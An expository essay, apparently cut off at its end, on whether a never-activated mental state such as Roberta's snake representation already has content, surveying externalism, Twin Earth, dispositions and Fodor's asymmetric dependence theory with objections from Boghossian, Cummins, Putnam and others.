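# Dispositions to Be Triggered by the World and the Content of Unactivated Mental States

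## Mental content, externalism and unactivated states

Mental content is what a thought, belief or desire is about. A person's thought that the dog is hungry, for example, is about a dog, and it can be right or wrong. Many philosophers have tried to explain this in terms of causes. Roughly, a state in someone's head is about dogs because dogs cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the recent history of this idea to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe. The idea leaves open whether a state's content depends on what has caused it or on what would cause it. The answer rarely matters for states that people use every day, but it matters a lot for a state that nothing has ever activated.

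Suppose Roberta grew up on an island without snakes and has never encountered one, seen a picture of one or heard anyone mention them. Her brain contains an item, M, connected to her visual system so that a snake in plain view would activate it. Her attention would then jump to the animal, and she might step back and think something like "there is one of those". Nothing has activated M yet. Is M already about snakes?

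### Content and vehicle

One can describe M without mentioning snakes, as a group of neurons in a certain place that fire in a certain pattern. Philosophers call M, described this way, a vehicle. A vehicle may carry content, as the ink on a page carries the meaning of a word. A word in capitals conventionally names a concept, which is a mental representation that can be a constituent of thoughts, so SNAKE is the concept that is about snakes. The question about Roberta is whether M is already SNAKE or only a group of neurons that might become SNAKE one day.

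Content makes error possible. Suppose a coil of rope activates M. If M is about snakes, Roberta has mistaken the rope for a snake, but if M has no content, she has made no mistake, because the rope has only made some neurons fire.

This distinguishes content from the sense in which smoke means fire. Smoke means fire only where there is a fire, so it can't mean fire falsely (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A red octagon at a crossroads means "stop" even if a driver ignores it or a prankster has put it in the wrong place, but it has that meaning only by convention. Nobody arranged for M to mean anything. Causal theorists want to explain content that allows for error and doesn't depend on convention, without relying on other notions of meaning.

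### States that are not active

A representation is active when it occurs in a mental process, that is, when the person is thinking or perceiving with it. Philosophers also call this tokening. At any moment, very few of a person's mental states are active, and a state can be inactive in more than one way.

Some mental states have never been active. A baby who has had only milk would screw up her face at a drop of lemon juice, but whatever state registers sourness in her has not yet been active. Roberta's M is also a never-triggered state. Here, a stimulus "triggers" a representation if it activates it without serving as evidence for it, though writers on innateness also use the word for the first acquisition of a representation.

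Dormant states are not active now, but ordinary circumstances would activate them. A woman chopping onions, for example, is not thinking of her telephone number, but she would give it if someone asked.

A state is inert if no ordinary circumstance would activate it. For example, a trace of a childhood neighbour's name might survive in a man's brain even though no prompt, photograph or visit to the old street would bring the name back. A state is also inert if activating it would change nothing further, like a wall switch that still clicks after its wires have been cut.

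These labels overlap, because "never triggered" describes a state's past while "dormant" and "inert" describe what would happen to it. M has never been triggered, and it is dormant because a snake would activate it. The woman's memory of the telephone number is also dormant, but she once learned the number and has recited it many times since. Much of the dispute concerns whether that past matters to what a state is about.

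### Twin Earth and arthritis

Two stories from the 1970s persuaded most philosophers that content depends on more than the state of the thinker's head.

The older one, from Putnam's *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975), is about words. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth, where people even speak English. But the liquid in its lakes and rain is XYZ, Putnam's abbreviation for a long and complicated chemical formula, rather than H2O. At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody could tell it from water by looking or tasting. In 1750, before chemists on either planet could have found the difference, an Earthling, Oscar1, and his Twin Earth counterpart, Oscar2, both use the word "water". They may be alike even in their feelings and interior monologue. Yet Oscar1's word applies to H2O and not to XYZ, and the reverse is true of Oscar2's.

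Putnam used this to challenge two traditional assumptions: that knowing a word's meaning is just being in a certain psychological state, and that meaning determines extension, the set of things the word is true of. He meant narrow psychological states, which do not require anything to exist besides the person who is in them. Jealousy, in the ordinary sense, is not narrow, because a man who is jealous of his neighbour must have a neighbour. Putnam added that nobody had ever thought knowing a meaning was a continuous state of consciousness, so the states could be dormant. If the Oscars share all their narrow states and their words still differ in extension, the two assumptions cannot both be true.

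Putnam argues that "water" already excluded XYZ in 1750, when no one could have told the two liquids apart. His argument starts from how people teach such words. Someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" conveys that anything counts as water if it is the same liquid as the one in the glass. Finding out which liquids are the same takes investigation, possibly over centuries. The liquid in the glass and in the local lakes therefore partly determines what the word applies to.

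Other people can also help determine what a person's word refers to. Putnam said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two trees were exactly the same. His word "elm" still applied only to elms, because some speakers in his community could tell the difference.

Tyler Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, took up the social side and applied it to beliefs. He describes a patient who has many true beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. The patient also fears that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that it can't have, since arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then imagines that the same man had lived through the same physical history from birth, had the same sensations, made the same movements and heard the same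 words, but in a community where "arthritis" also covers various rheumatoid ailments outside the joints, including the one in his thigh. On Burge's interpretation, the word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis there, the patient knows no other word that does, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. So he does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh. He believes something else, which may well be true.

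Only the practice of other speakers differs between the two situations. The man's body and brain are the same in both, and Burge stresses that his dispositions to behave are too. The doctor's correction does not make the difference, since the patient could have died as soon as he first voiced his fear.

Putnam and Burge supported externalism, the view that content depends partly on things outside the thinker's body, so physical duplicates can differ in content. Burge calls his version anti-individualism. But neither of their stories includes anyone like Roberta. The world has had plenty of time to act on Oscar1, who has been drinking water all his life, and on the patient, who has been talking about arthritis for years.

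### Supervenience

Philosophers usually state the disagreement between externalists and their opponents in terms of supervenience. A-properties supervene on B-properties if and only if no two things can differ in their A-properties without also differing in their B-properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* illustrates this with a perfect forger, whose copy of El Greco's *A View of Toledo* matches the original down to the last molecule of pigment. The arrangement of colours on a canvas supervenes on its microphysical properties, because the arrangement could not change without a change in the paint. Authorship does not supervene on those properties, because El Greco painted only one of the two matching canvases.

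The word "can" in the definition makes supervenience a claim about what is possible. Even if every pair of physical duplicates that ever existed agreed in content, supervenience would fail if such a pair could disagree. This is why a planet that does not exist can count against a supervenience claim.

An internalist thinks that duplicating a person duplicates everything the person thinks. Burge denies this. As Egan describes his conclusion in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic*, the content of beliefs and desires does not supervene on those states of the individual that can be specified without mentioning content. But supervenience is only a pattern of covariation, and according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, philosophers worried early on that it might be only a sign that one thing determines another, rather than the determination itself. If content does not supervene on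 the brain, something else matters too, which might be the thinker's history, her present surroundings, or the laws that link her states to things she has never encountered.

### Dispositions

A grain of salt that is never put into water is still soluble. Solubility is a disposition whose stimulus is being put into water and whose manifestation is dissolving. Some dispositions are harder to describe this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of fragility, since shattering and cracking seem to be manifestations of it, but it is less clear whether splintering is.

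The salt would dissolve because its ions form a crystal that water molecules can pull apart. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, calls this structure the causal basis and distinguishes it from the disposition itself, the manifestation and the circumstances that bring the manifestation about. The salt has this basis even while it sits in the jar, and a disposition can exist without ever being manifested.

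The same description fits Roberta. The stimulus is a snake in view, the manifestation is the activation of M, and the basis is whatever in her eyes and brain would allow the snake to activate M. In discussions of content, this basis is called the sustaining mechanism.

C. B. Martin pointed out a problem with defining a disposition by a conditional alone, without its basis, as in "salt is soluble if and only if it would dissolve if someone put it in water". The problem is that testing a thing can change it. A dead wire might be rigged to become live at the instant a conductor touches it. The conditional "if a conductor touched it, current would flow" is then true of the wire even while it is dead. David Lewis answered by bringing the basis back in. On his analysis, which *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* discusses, a thing has a disposition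 only if it has an intrinsic property that it would keep for long enough to produce the response. The same problem can arise for mental states. If the sight of a snake would build the connection to M on the spot and then activate M through it, it would be true of Roberta today that a snake would activate M, although the mechanism that is supposed to make it true does not yet exist.

The thought that a mind might have an idea the way salt has solubility is old. In 1647 Descartes replied to Henricus Regius, a professor of medicine and former follower, who had claimed that the mind has no need of innate ideas. In the passages collected as *Descartes on innate ideas*, he protested that by innate ideas he had never meant anything distinct from the mind's own faculty of thinking. He called ideas innate in the sense in which gout or gravel (stones in the kidney or bladder) is innate in some families.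 Babies in these families do not suffer from gout in the womb, but are "born with a certain disposition" to contract it.

Gross and Rey, in *Innateness*, take the point to be that nobody credits newborns with actually entertaining geometrical ideas. The ideas are available to them, but may need suitable circumstances to become active. In a passage quoted in Texeira's *Leibniz and the Cartesian Epistemology*, Descartes says that external things transmit to us through the senses something that "gave the mind occasion to form these ideas", rather than the ideas themselves. A snake would give Roberta such an occasion. The occasion need not be an example of what the idea is about, however. Descartes thought that a child who first sees a triangle on paper conceives a true triangle, even though a magnifying glass would show that the inked lines are crooked.

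The comparison with gout is loose at one important point, because a baby with a disposition to contract gout does not have gout. Read strictly, the comparison would give Roberta only a disposition to acquire SNAKE, not SNAKE itself. Gross and Rey also mention a disposition to have a concept activated, which is different because a person must already have a concept for it to be activated.

### Actual and possible causes

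Two accounts differ on which causes give M its content. On a historical account, a representation is about whatever has in fact activated or produced it in the right way. On a dispositional account, it is about whatever would activate it, whether or not that thing ever has. Philosophers also call the dispositional account nomic, from the Greek word for law, because it relies on a lawful connection between snakes and M rather than on any particular encounter with a snake.

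Each has a homely model. Stampe asked what makes a photograph a picture of Judy and not of her identical twin Trudy. It can't be resemblance, since the photograph resembles both equally. Judy was the one in front of the camera, and that is a fact about what actually happened. A smoke alarm fresh out of its box invites the other way of thinking. It has never sounded, but it seems natural to call it a smoke alarm already, on the strength of what smoke would do to it. (A defender of the historical account might say that it counts as one only because a manufacturer designed it for the purpose. M had no manufacturer.)

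On a dispositional account, M can already be about snakes, whereas on a historical account it is not yet about them, and Roberta's first encounter or encounters with snakes would change what M is about as well as what it does. The accounts also differ on supervenience. If dispositions fix content, two creatures whose representations would be activated by the same things must have the same content. If history fixes content, such creatures can differ in content, provided that their pasts differ. Critics have therefore used Twin Earth against the dispositional account, since a glass of H2O would activate Oscar2's symbol just as readily as a glass of XYZ.

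Neither account can count every cause of M's activation as part of M's content. Snakes would activate M, but so would a garden hose seen at dusk, and M is not supposed to be about hoses. A dispositional account needs a principle that includes snakes and excludes hoses without assuming what M means. Jerry Fodor's proposal, asymmetric dependence, is that hoses would activate M only because snakes would, and not the other way round.

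## How a disposition to be triggered could fix content

The simplest dispositional account says that a state M means F if and only if Fs would activate M, and it has no principle for excluding hoses from M's content. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, traces a family of theories to a similar formula that gives only a sufficient condition: a mental symbol expresses a property if it is a law that things with that property cause the symbol to occur. He notes that such a law can hold even if nothing has the property, as long as things with the property would cause the symbol if there were any. So it can be a law that snakes activate M although no snake has ever come near Roberta.

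These laws are looser than the laws of physics. Putnam compares them to the laws of geology in *A Theory of Reference*, a chapter about Fodor from his Gifford lectures. Geologists may say that, other things being equal, rocks of one stratum lie below rocks of another, and still expect exceptions.

Most snakes, though, will never activate anything in Roberta. Cummins, in *Covariance II*, explains why this is awkward for a causal theorist. If only some snakes would activate M, then M might be about only those snakes. To avoid this, the theorist has to say that any snake would activate M if it had a fair chance, and then explain what a fair chance is. For Roberta, perhaps the snake only has to be nearby in daylight while she is looking at it. For a physicist's concept PROTON, a fair chance presumably includes the right instruments and the right inferences from what the physicist already believes.

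### The disjunction problem

Things that activate a state when they shouldn't are a worse problem. Suppose a farmer has a state, C, that cows activate. Walking home on a dark night, he sees a horse behind a hedge, and the horse activates C. He seems to have mistaken a horse for a cow. But on the simple account, C is about whatever would activate it, and that includes horses on dark nights. C therefore means "cow or horse on a dark night", and the farmer is right. Any other apparent mistake would turn out to be correct for the same reason. Fodor made this difficulty famous in 1984, and philosophers call it the disjunction problem because the content assigned to C contains an "or".

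A purely dispositional account is especially vulnerable to the problem, because on such an account even mistakes that nobody has made help fix content. Roberta would mistake a hose for a snake at dusk, so M is partly about hoses even if she has never made that mistake.

The problem also arises without any mistake. In one of Boghossian's examples, the thought that platypuses are not mammals causes someone to think that cows are. Something other than a cow has activated COW, though the person has not mistaken anything for a cow. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa observe in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* that someone who hears the question "What kind of animal is named Fido?" may likewise think of dogs without believing anything false. In the entry itself, they add other unwanted causes, including drugs, electrodes, brain tumours and the steps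 between a dog and the brain. A dog activates DOG by casting a pattern of light on the retina, and the same pattern would activate DOG if it came from somewhere else.

Mariano complains in *Double Disjunctivitis* that Fodor concentrated on the many causes of a single symbol and largely overlooked the many symbols that a single thing can cause. A snake in view would activate M, but also whatever state speeds up Roberta's heart and whatever state registers something long and thin on the ground. This is a problem for the simple account, which implies that all of these states mean snake.

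### Ideal and normal conditions

The farmer misidentified the horse because it was dark. An obvious repair is to count only what would activate a state in good conditions. Stampe proposed a repair of this kind in 1977. A tree usually adds one ring a year, though it may add none in a very bad year. Twelve rings still mean that the tree lived for twelve years, because their meaning depends on what happens in normal conditions. Boghossian lists Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) among the theories built on the same causal formula, and Cummins reports that Fodor himself briefly favoured a version with ideal conditions.

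On this version, C means whatever would activate it when the farmer is undrugged and has an unobstructed view in good light from a reasonable distance. Cows would activate C under these conditions, but horses would not. The repair also works for a state that nothing has activated, because M can be about whatever would activate it in daylight even if Roberta has never been outdoors.

Adams and Aizawa set out several objections to this. Even in good light, a cow acts on the farmer through a pattern on his retina, so good light gives no reason to say that C means the cow rather than the pattern. Two more objections go back to a 1984 paper by Fodor. Good light gives no reason to say that C means cow rather than cow-in-good-light. And even if C means cow in good light, the theory must explain why it also means cow at night, when horses activate it too. One could say instead that C means cow by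 day and "cow or horse" by night, in which case the farmer was right after all. To rule this out, the theorist needs a reason to let the daytime conditions settle the meaning at night. That reason can't be that people apply COW correctly in those conditions, because correctness is what the theory is meant to explain.

Boghossian objects that almost anything could activate MAGPIE in someone with suitable background beliefs. A woman sees a currawong, an Australian bird that people might mistake for a magpie. Even in perfect light and with excellent eyesight, she thinks it is a magpie because she believes that she is in Australia and that there are no currawongs there. Someone who believes whatever the Pope says might think the bird is a magpie because the Pope said it was.

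Conditions in which only magpies would activate MAGPIE therefore have to exclude every set of beliefs that could cause something else to activate it. Boghossian argues that there is no end to these sets. The theorist also has to exclude them without mentioning what the beliefs are about, because the theory is supposed to explain how mental states come to be about anything. One can describe good light in physical terms, but nobody knows how to describe the absence of the belief that the Pope is always right about birds without mentioning popes or birds.

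Boghossian also argues that nobody could recognise the right conditions even if they existed. To check that some physical conditions exclude a belief, we would have to know what is physically necessary for having that belief, and so for having its content. Most causal theorists offer only sufficient conditions for content. Even if they offered necessary conditions, the list of beliefs to exclude would be endless. This argument is weaker than his first, since a theory could be true even if nobody could verify it.

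How far the objection applies to Roberta depends on how M is connected to the rest of her mind. M might belong to a fast visual system that her beliefs don't affect. Then no opinion about popes or birds would activate it, and the list of ideal conditions for activating it might be short. But a concept is a constituent of thoughts. If M is the concept SNAKE, it should also become active when a guide whispers that something venomous is under the log, and whether it does will depend on what she believes about the guide and about venom. So the more M behaves like a concept, the harder it is to state those ideal conditions.

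### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor concluded that it was a mistake to look for conditions in which only cows activate COW. Cows, horses, questions and other thoughts all activate COW, and it means cow every time. He called this the robustness of meaning. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), and with revisions in *A Theory of Content* (1990), he tried to pick out the cause that fixes content by its relation to the other causes. As Adams and Aizawa state the theory, a symbol S means X if:

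1. It is a law that Xs cause S.
2. For all Ys that are not Xs, if Ys as such actually cause S, then their causing S depends asymmetrically on Xs causing S.
3. This dependence is synchronic, meaning that it holds at a given time and is not a matter of which connection came first.

One law depends asymmetrically on another if it would fail without the other but the other would not fail without it. In the farmer's case, horses activate C only because the farmer takes them for cows. If cows no longer activated C, horses would not activate it either. But if horses no longer activated C, perhaps because the farmer had bought a better lamp and learned to recognise a horse's outline, cows still would. The horse law therefore depends asymmetrically on the cow law, so C means cow, and the farmer's thought about the animal behind the hedge was false.

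The same test is supposed to rule out the disjunctive content "cow or horse". If cows stopped activating C, the law that cows or horses activate C would fail too. But that law would also fail if only horses stopped activating C, and cows would still activate C.

The dependence must be synchronic, which excludes some cases where one connection merely grew out of another. In Pavlovian conditioning, food makes a dog salivate, and later a bell does too because it was paired with food. But salivation does not mean food in the way a thought can. Once the dog is conditioned, the bell might keep making it salivate for a while even if food no longer did.

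Mariano lists two more of Fodor's 1990 conditions. Some occurrences of S must be caused by things other than Xs. Xs must also actually have caused some occurrences of S, which departs from a purely dispositional account. The first of these conditions keeps the theory from assigning meaning to too many things. If only fire ever caused smoke, for instance, there would be no other causes to test, and smoke would qualify too easily as a symbol for fire. In *Naturalizing Meaning*, Rønning (2008) calls the view that everything has meaning pan-semanticism, and says any theory of content must avoid it.

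M fails both of the extra requirements because nothing has activated it. On the shorter list, if "actually cause" refers to events that have happened, then no hose has actually caused Roberta's M, and the dependence condition has nothing to exclude. M would then mean snake, but by the same reasoning it would also mean hose, as long as it is a law that hoses activate M. A theorist who wants M to be only about snakes has to apply the condition to laws, so that the law about hoses must depend on the law about snakes, whether or not either law has ever operated. Adams and Aizawa explain the theory informally in terms of laws, so this reading is natural.

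### Which law depends on which

Cummins denies that the dependence is asymmetric. He discusses mice and shrews, but his argument applies equally to cows and horses. Cows activate C by looking a certain way to the farmer, and on dark nights horses activate it by looking that way too. Three links could therefore break: the one from cows to that look, the one from horses to that look, and the one from that look to C.

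| What changes | Do cows activate C? | Do horses activate C? |
|---|---|---|
| Horses no longer look like cows to the farmer | Yes | No |
| Cows no longer have their usual look | No | Yes |
| The usual look of a cow no longer activates C | No | No |

The asymmetry appears only if one breaks the horse law by changing how horses look and the cow law by disconnecting the look from C. If a disease disfigured all the cows instead, horses would still activate C even though cows no longer did. Cummins admits that Fodor could specify in the theory which link to break in each case, but he doubts that the result would explain why C means cow, even if it gave the right answers.

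Cummins also describes a girl called Broomhilda who has never seen a mouse. Her tribe needs mice for a potion, but mice are rare, so the children practise catching shrews. Broomhilda couldn't tell the two apart by looking, but she knows that they differ, since only mice work in the potion. Cummins holds that her symbol means mouse. Yet the symbol would have no connection to shrews if the tribe did not want mice, and none to mice if she had not practised on shrews, so neither connection is more basic. Fodor replies that only her present dispositions count, however she acquired them. That answers the point about her training, but it doesn't explain which present disposition makes her symbol mean mouse when mice and shrews look the same to her.

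Fodor's most careful statement of the dependence uses possible worlds, or ways things might have been. He adopted it after Ned Block pointed out that the sound "cow" might have meant tree. In a world where it did, trees would cause people to say "cow" and cows would not. So it can't be true that in every world where cows don't cause the word, nothing else does. Fodor answered that Block's world differs from ours in two ways, because the word has lost its connection with cows and gained one with trees. According to Boghossian and Mariano, Fodor's revised requirement is that some world where only cows cause the symbol is nearer to ours than any world where other things cause it and cows don't.

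Boghossian replies that this brings back the special conditions Fodor wanted to avoid. Unless there is a world in which cows alone cause the symbol, nothing favours cows over a more complicated combination of causes that includes cows. Fodor accepts that such worlds must exist but says that, unlike ideal conditions, they are impossible given the actual laws, because each violates one of those laws. Boghossian doesn't think this difference helps. But Fodor may have a better defence than Boghossian allows, because he doesn't have to list the beliefs that people lack in the cows-only world. He only needs that world to be nearer than its rivals, so this defence depends on what makes one world nearer than another.

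For Fodor, the fact that pictures of cats make people say "cat" must depend on the fact that cats do, and not the other way round. Putnam questions whether the dependence runs only one way. He grants that if cats didn't cause the word, that would most likely be because it meant something else, and then the pictures wouldn't cause it either. But if the pictures didn't cause the word, one likely reason would be that most people had forgotten what cats look like. Cats would then stop causing it too, so the dependence would run both ways. Putnam suggests a reply on Fodor's behalf. Even in that world, a few biologists would recognise cats, so cats would still sometimes cause the word. Apples sometimes cause it too, in odd circumstances, but Fodor could say that this is not a law.

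Putnam thinks "soldier" is a harder case for Fodor. Both soldiers and people pretending to be soldiers cause people to use the word. The pretenders would stop causing it if people became infallible at detecting them, but a world like that seems very far from ours. Putnam thinks a world where the word has a different meaning is nearer. Real soldiers would not cause people to use the word there either, so the dependence is again symmetric.

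Boghossian makes a related argument with Putnam's water and XYZ. Fodor held that it takes fewer changes to reach a world where only H2O causes "water" than one where only XYZ does. Both worlds require people to become able to tell the liquids apart, but the XYZ-only world also requires a change in their disposition to apply the word only to the same kind of stuff as their local samples. Boghossian points out that this comparison assumes both liquids are equally easy to detect. A tiny change to the tissue in people's noses might make XYZ stink, while H2O remained hard to tell from other liquids. The XYZ-only world might then be physically nearer, even with the change of disposition. Fodor could insist that a change in people's intentions matters more than a change in their noses, but then he would be using facts about content to measure how near the worlds are.

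The same difficulty arises when we ask what would happen to M if Roberta learned to tell snakes from hoses. Snakes might still activate it and hoses might not, which is the result Fodor needs. It would not help to explain this by saying that M means snake. A defender could appeal to how Roberta learns, for example that she stops jumping at things that turn out to be harmless. But M's content would then depend on her dispositions to learn as well as on the disposition that snakes would set off today.

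Fodor might reject the demand for an ordering of worlds. In a passage from 1990 that Rønning quotes, he says that laws relating properties are more basic than truths about what would happen to individuals, and that someone can know that a law holds with little idea of what would happen as a result. This protects the theory from some of Putnam's odder questions. But no one has ever seen M become active, so there is no record of snakes or hoses activating it. If two people disagree about whether the hose law depends on the snake law, they seem to have no way to argue about it except by asking what would happen if one law failed.

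### Between the snake and the brain

Adams and Aizawa raised a different problem in 1994. The activation of C is an event in the farmer's brain, perhaps the firing of some neurons. An electrode could make the same neurons fire, and perhaps a hallucinogen could too. The electrode would still work if cows stopped activating C, so its power to activate C does not depend on the cow law. If one can set off nearly any brain event artificially, hardly any mental symbol meets Fodor's condition.

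Robert Rupert's best test theory avoids much of this difficulty by counting only the encounters a person has actually had. On that theory, an electrode doesn't matter to someone who has never had one in his head. But the theory doesn't help in Roberta's case, because M has no record of encounters from which to work out its content. A dispositional theorist could instead require dependence only among causes that act through the senses. This would exclude electrodes and drugs without mentioning meaning. But the theorist would have to explain why the route matters so much, and causes that act through the senses raise another problem.

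A snake would activate M by casting a certain pattern on Roberta's retina. If that pattern could no longer activate M, snakes couldn't either. But if snakes changed their appearance, the old pattern would still activate M whenever something else produced it. So the law that snakes activate M depends asymmetrically on the law that the pattern does, and by Fodor's conditions M means the pattern.

Fodor's answer, as Boghossian reports it, relies on the same fact about beliefs that made ideal conditions so hard to state. A person with the right background beliefs can recognise a cow from a smell, a distant sound or a glimpse of a tail. Almost any stimulation could therefore activate COW, and a simple concept can't have an endless list of stimulations as its content. Adams and Aizawa respond that having many routes to a concept creates another problem. If the look of a dog stopped activating DOG,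 its bark would still activate it. If dogs stopped activating DOG because their looks and sounds changed, the old looks and sounds would still activate it. There may then be no single law on which all the others depend, in which case the theory assigns no content.

This makes M a bad case for Fodor. M's only link to snakes runs through the visual system, and the story mentions no beliefs of Roberta's that would provide another route. Fodor's defence works best for concepts that people use in many ways and connect to much of what they know. A representation that has not yet been activated may have only one narrow route, which favours the retinal pattern over the snake as its content.

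Adams and Aizawa also ask why asymmetric dependencies should exist at all, for example why foxes would be able to set off certain neurons only because dogs can. Answering that the neurons represent dogs and that foxes remind people of dogs would explain the dependence by the meaning, whereas Fodor wanted to explain the meaning by the dependence. In Roberta's case, one can at least begin without mentioning meaning, by saying that hoses would activate M because they look like snakes. But snakes also look like hoses, so resemblance alone doesn't explain why the snake law is the basic one.

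Fodor thought that a theory of content needed only a reliable connection to exist and did not have to describe the mechanism that produced it, even if that mechanism worked by inference. Cummins objects that this picks out representation without explaining it. He compares it to telling someone that caloric, the supposed substance of heat, is whatever increases in a pan of water on a lighted stove. The listener learns how to find caloric but not what it is. Similarly, if protons activate PROTON only because the physicist draws inferences from other things she represents, someone who explains her concept by its connection to protons has assumed that she can already represent things. The objection has less force against M if no inference comes between the snake and M.

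According to Jason Bridges, whose 2006 argument Adams and Aizawa summarise, this approach conflicts with causal theorists' view that eyes and brains explain why snakes reliably activate states about snakes. If being about snakes just is being reliably activated by snakes, he argues, then nothing can explain why snakes activate those states, just as no mechanism gives gold its atomic number. Solubility suggests a reply. To be soluble is to be disposed to dissolve, and no mechanism makes soluble things in general soluble, but the structure of salt explains why salt in particular dissolves. In the same way, the wiring of Roberta's visual system could explain why snakes would activate M, even if being activated by snakes is part of what it is to be SNAKE.

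### Mermaids, witches and negation

A dispositional account has a clear advantage with concepts of things that do not exist. No mermaid has ever activated anyone's concept MERMAID. Paintings, stories and actresses in costume have, but the concept is not about them. Without the added requirement of an actual cause, Fodor's theory still allows a law that mermaids activate MERMAID, because the law connects the property of being a mermaid with the concept and can hold even if no mermaids exist. An actress would activate the concept only because she looks the way a mermaid would. If people learned to spot the costume at once, she would stop activating it, but a real mermaid would still do so.

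Someone who thinks that content always requires a real example needs a different account of MERMAID, and the usual suggestion is that such concepts have parts. UNICORN might consist of HORSE, HORN and a way of combining them, and each part could get its content from things that exist. MERMAID could likewise consist of WOMAN and FISH TAIL. This is plausible in these two cases, but Boghossian sees no reason to believe that every concept without examples must be complex. A purely dispositional account does not require that assumption.

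However, the account does not cover everything that doesn't exist. Nineteenth-century astronomers looked for a planet called Vulcan inside Mercury's orbit and never found it. Adams and Aizawa note that laws connect properties, not individuals, so no law could connect Vulcan with a concept VULCAN. If VULCAN is instead short for a description, such as "the planet inside Mercury's orbit", its content comes from the concepts in the description.

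Concepts of impossible things are harder still. Putnam's example is "witch". Fodor could say that witches would cause the word if there were any. But Putnam suspects that the idea of a magical power makes no sense. If something that people called magic happened regularly, this would show that the world had different laws, not that there was real magic. If witches are impossible for this reason, there is no possible situation in which to ask what a witch would activate. Even if witches are possible, Putnam says, no natural science could support the claim that they would activate the concept. By contrast, the idea of a woman with a fish's tail does not contradict itself, although the laws of biology may rule her out. The further a thing is from what the actual laws allow, the less we can infer from those laws about what it would activate.

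In 2013, Angela Mendelovici gave an example of a representation that is often active but never applies to anything. In her example, a person has a representation that means intrinsically heavy, or heavy whatever the gravity. Nothing is heavy in this way, yet stones and anvils on Earth would reliably activate the representation. The person might conclude that an anvil would be just as hard to lift on the Moon, which makes sense if the representation means intrinsically heavy. On a dispositional account, the representation seems to mean some property that stones and anvils really have, and then her mistake is hard to explain. If an incorrect theory of weight can shape a concept in this way, what would activate the concept is a poor guide to its content.

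Putnam also gives an example of existing things that may never activate the word for them. Suppose someone coins "superbillionaire" for anyone with at least a hundred billion dollars. Half a dozen people have that much, but they hide it, and neither they nor the people around them ever use the word. Superbillionaires may never cause anyone to say the word, but it still applies to them. Fodor could say that they would cause people to say it if people knew the relevant facts. Putnam answers that one can't tell which facts are relevant without knowing what the word means. He thinks Fodor's best reply would be to exclude words with definitions, but that working out which words have definitions already requires interpreting the language.

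Logical and mathematical concepts are outside the account for a simpler reason. NOT and PLUS are about negation and addition, which are abstract, and abstract things do not cause neurons to fire. Causal theorists usually accept this limit. They say that the right kind of causal connection is sufficient for content but not necessary, and that NOT might get its content from its role in inference instead. Kripke separately asks whether a person's dispositions to give answers could determine that she means addition.

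This concession removes the "only if" from the account. Roberta's M may still be about snakes because snakes would activate it in the right way. But if nothing would activate some other state of hers, it no longer follows that the state has no content.

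## Whether content needs an actual causal history

On a purely dispositional account, M is about snakes because of what snakes would do to it, even though none has ever come near Roberta. Twin Earth is the usual reason for thinking that the past matters too. Aydede (1997), in *Pure Informational Semantics and the Narrow/Broad Dichotomy*, argues that Fodor's theory, like any purely dispositional one, gives Oscar1 and Oscar2 the same content. Critics take this to refute such theories. Their argument runs as follows:

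1. On a purely dispositional account, a concept is about whatever would activate it, leaving out causes that work only because other causes do, such as the horse on a dark night.
2. Oscar1 and Oscar2 are physically alike, so the same things would activate WATER in each of them.
3. H2O would activate WATER in either twin, and so would XYZ.
4. Neither of these dispositions depends asymmetrically on the other.
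5. So, on this account, WATER is about "H2O or XYZ" in both twins.
6. But Oscar1's WATER is about H2O and not XYZ, and Oscar2's is about XYZ and not H2O.
7. So the account is false.

Suppose Oscar1 visits Twin Earth in 1750, looks at a lake and thinks that it is full of water. Putnam would say that he is wrong. But if his concept WATER is about "H2O or XYZ", he is right. The twins' thoughts would also have the same content, so the story that persuaded most philosophers of externalism would not be an example of it.

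Fodor can't easily deny the second premise. The concept WATER is about something outside the head, but on his theory the mechanism that makes it about that thing is mostly inside. Aydede concludes that although everyone classes the theory as externalist, it is internalist in this respect, because duplicating the mechanism duplicates the content.

Fodor once denied the fourth premise by appealing to people's policy of using "water" only for the same kind of stuff as their local samples. Aydede objects that a theory of concepts can't rely on people's policies about how to use them, because having a policy already requires having concepts. Without the policies, Fodor has to appeal to worlds where Oscar1 can tell the two liquids apart and applies WATER only to H2O. But in those worlds, Aydede says, Oscar1 has learned some chemistry and has new dispositions, whereas the question was how the dispositions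 he has now depend on one another.

This last objection may prove too much, because the farmer who learned to recognise a horse's outline also acquired new dispositions, and Fodor needs cases like his to show that any dependence is asymmetric. But Fodor's answer has another problem. If both Oscars studied chemistry, Oscar1 would keep WATER for H2O and Oscar2 would keep it for XYZ. Their dispositions were the same before they started, so this difference would come from the liquids in their lakes rather than from their dispositions.

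### Requiring an actual cause

One of the extra conditions Fodor proposed in 1990 was that a concept is about Xs only if Xs have actually activated it. H2O has activated Oscar1's WATER many times and XYZ never has, so his concept is about H2O.

Pitt, in *Nativism and the Theory of Content*, explains why Fodor wanted to require an actual causal history. On the purely dispositional version, nobody could have different concepts of two properties if the laws of nature prevented them from telling the properties apart. Fodor thought this was a form of verificationism, roughly the view that there is no difference in meaning where no test could reveal one. With the added requirement, a concept can be about one of two indistinguishable liquids because only that one has ever activated it.

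Every glass of H2O is also a glass of "H2O or XYZ", so in a sense things of the disjunctive kind have activated Oscar1's WATER too. To exclude the disjunctive content, Fodor has to require that a concept can have that content only if each of the two liquids has activated it. Even then, as Pitt notes, some verificationism remains, because a person who has encountered both liquids still can't have a separate concept of each. Taken strictly, the requirement also means that if someone slipped Oscar1 a single glass of XYZ and he drank it without noticing, he could end up with a concept of "H2O or XYZ".

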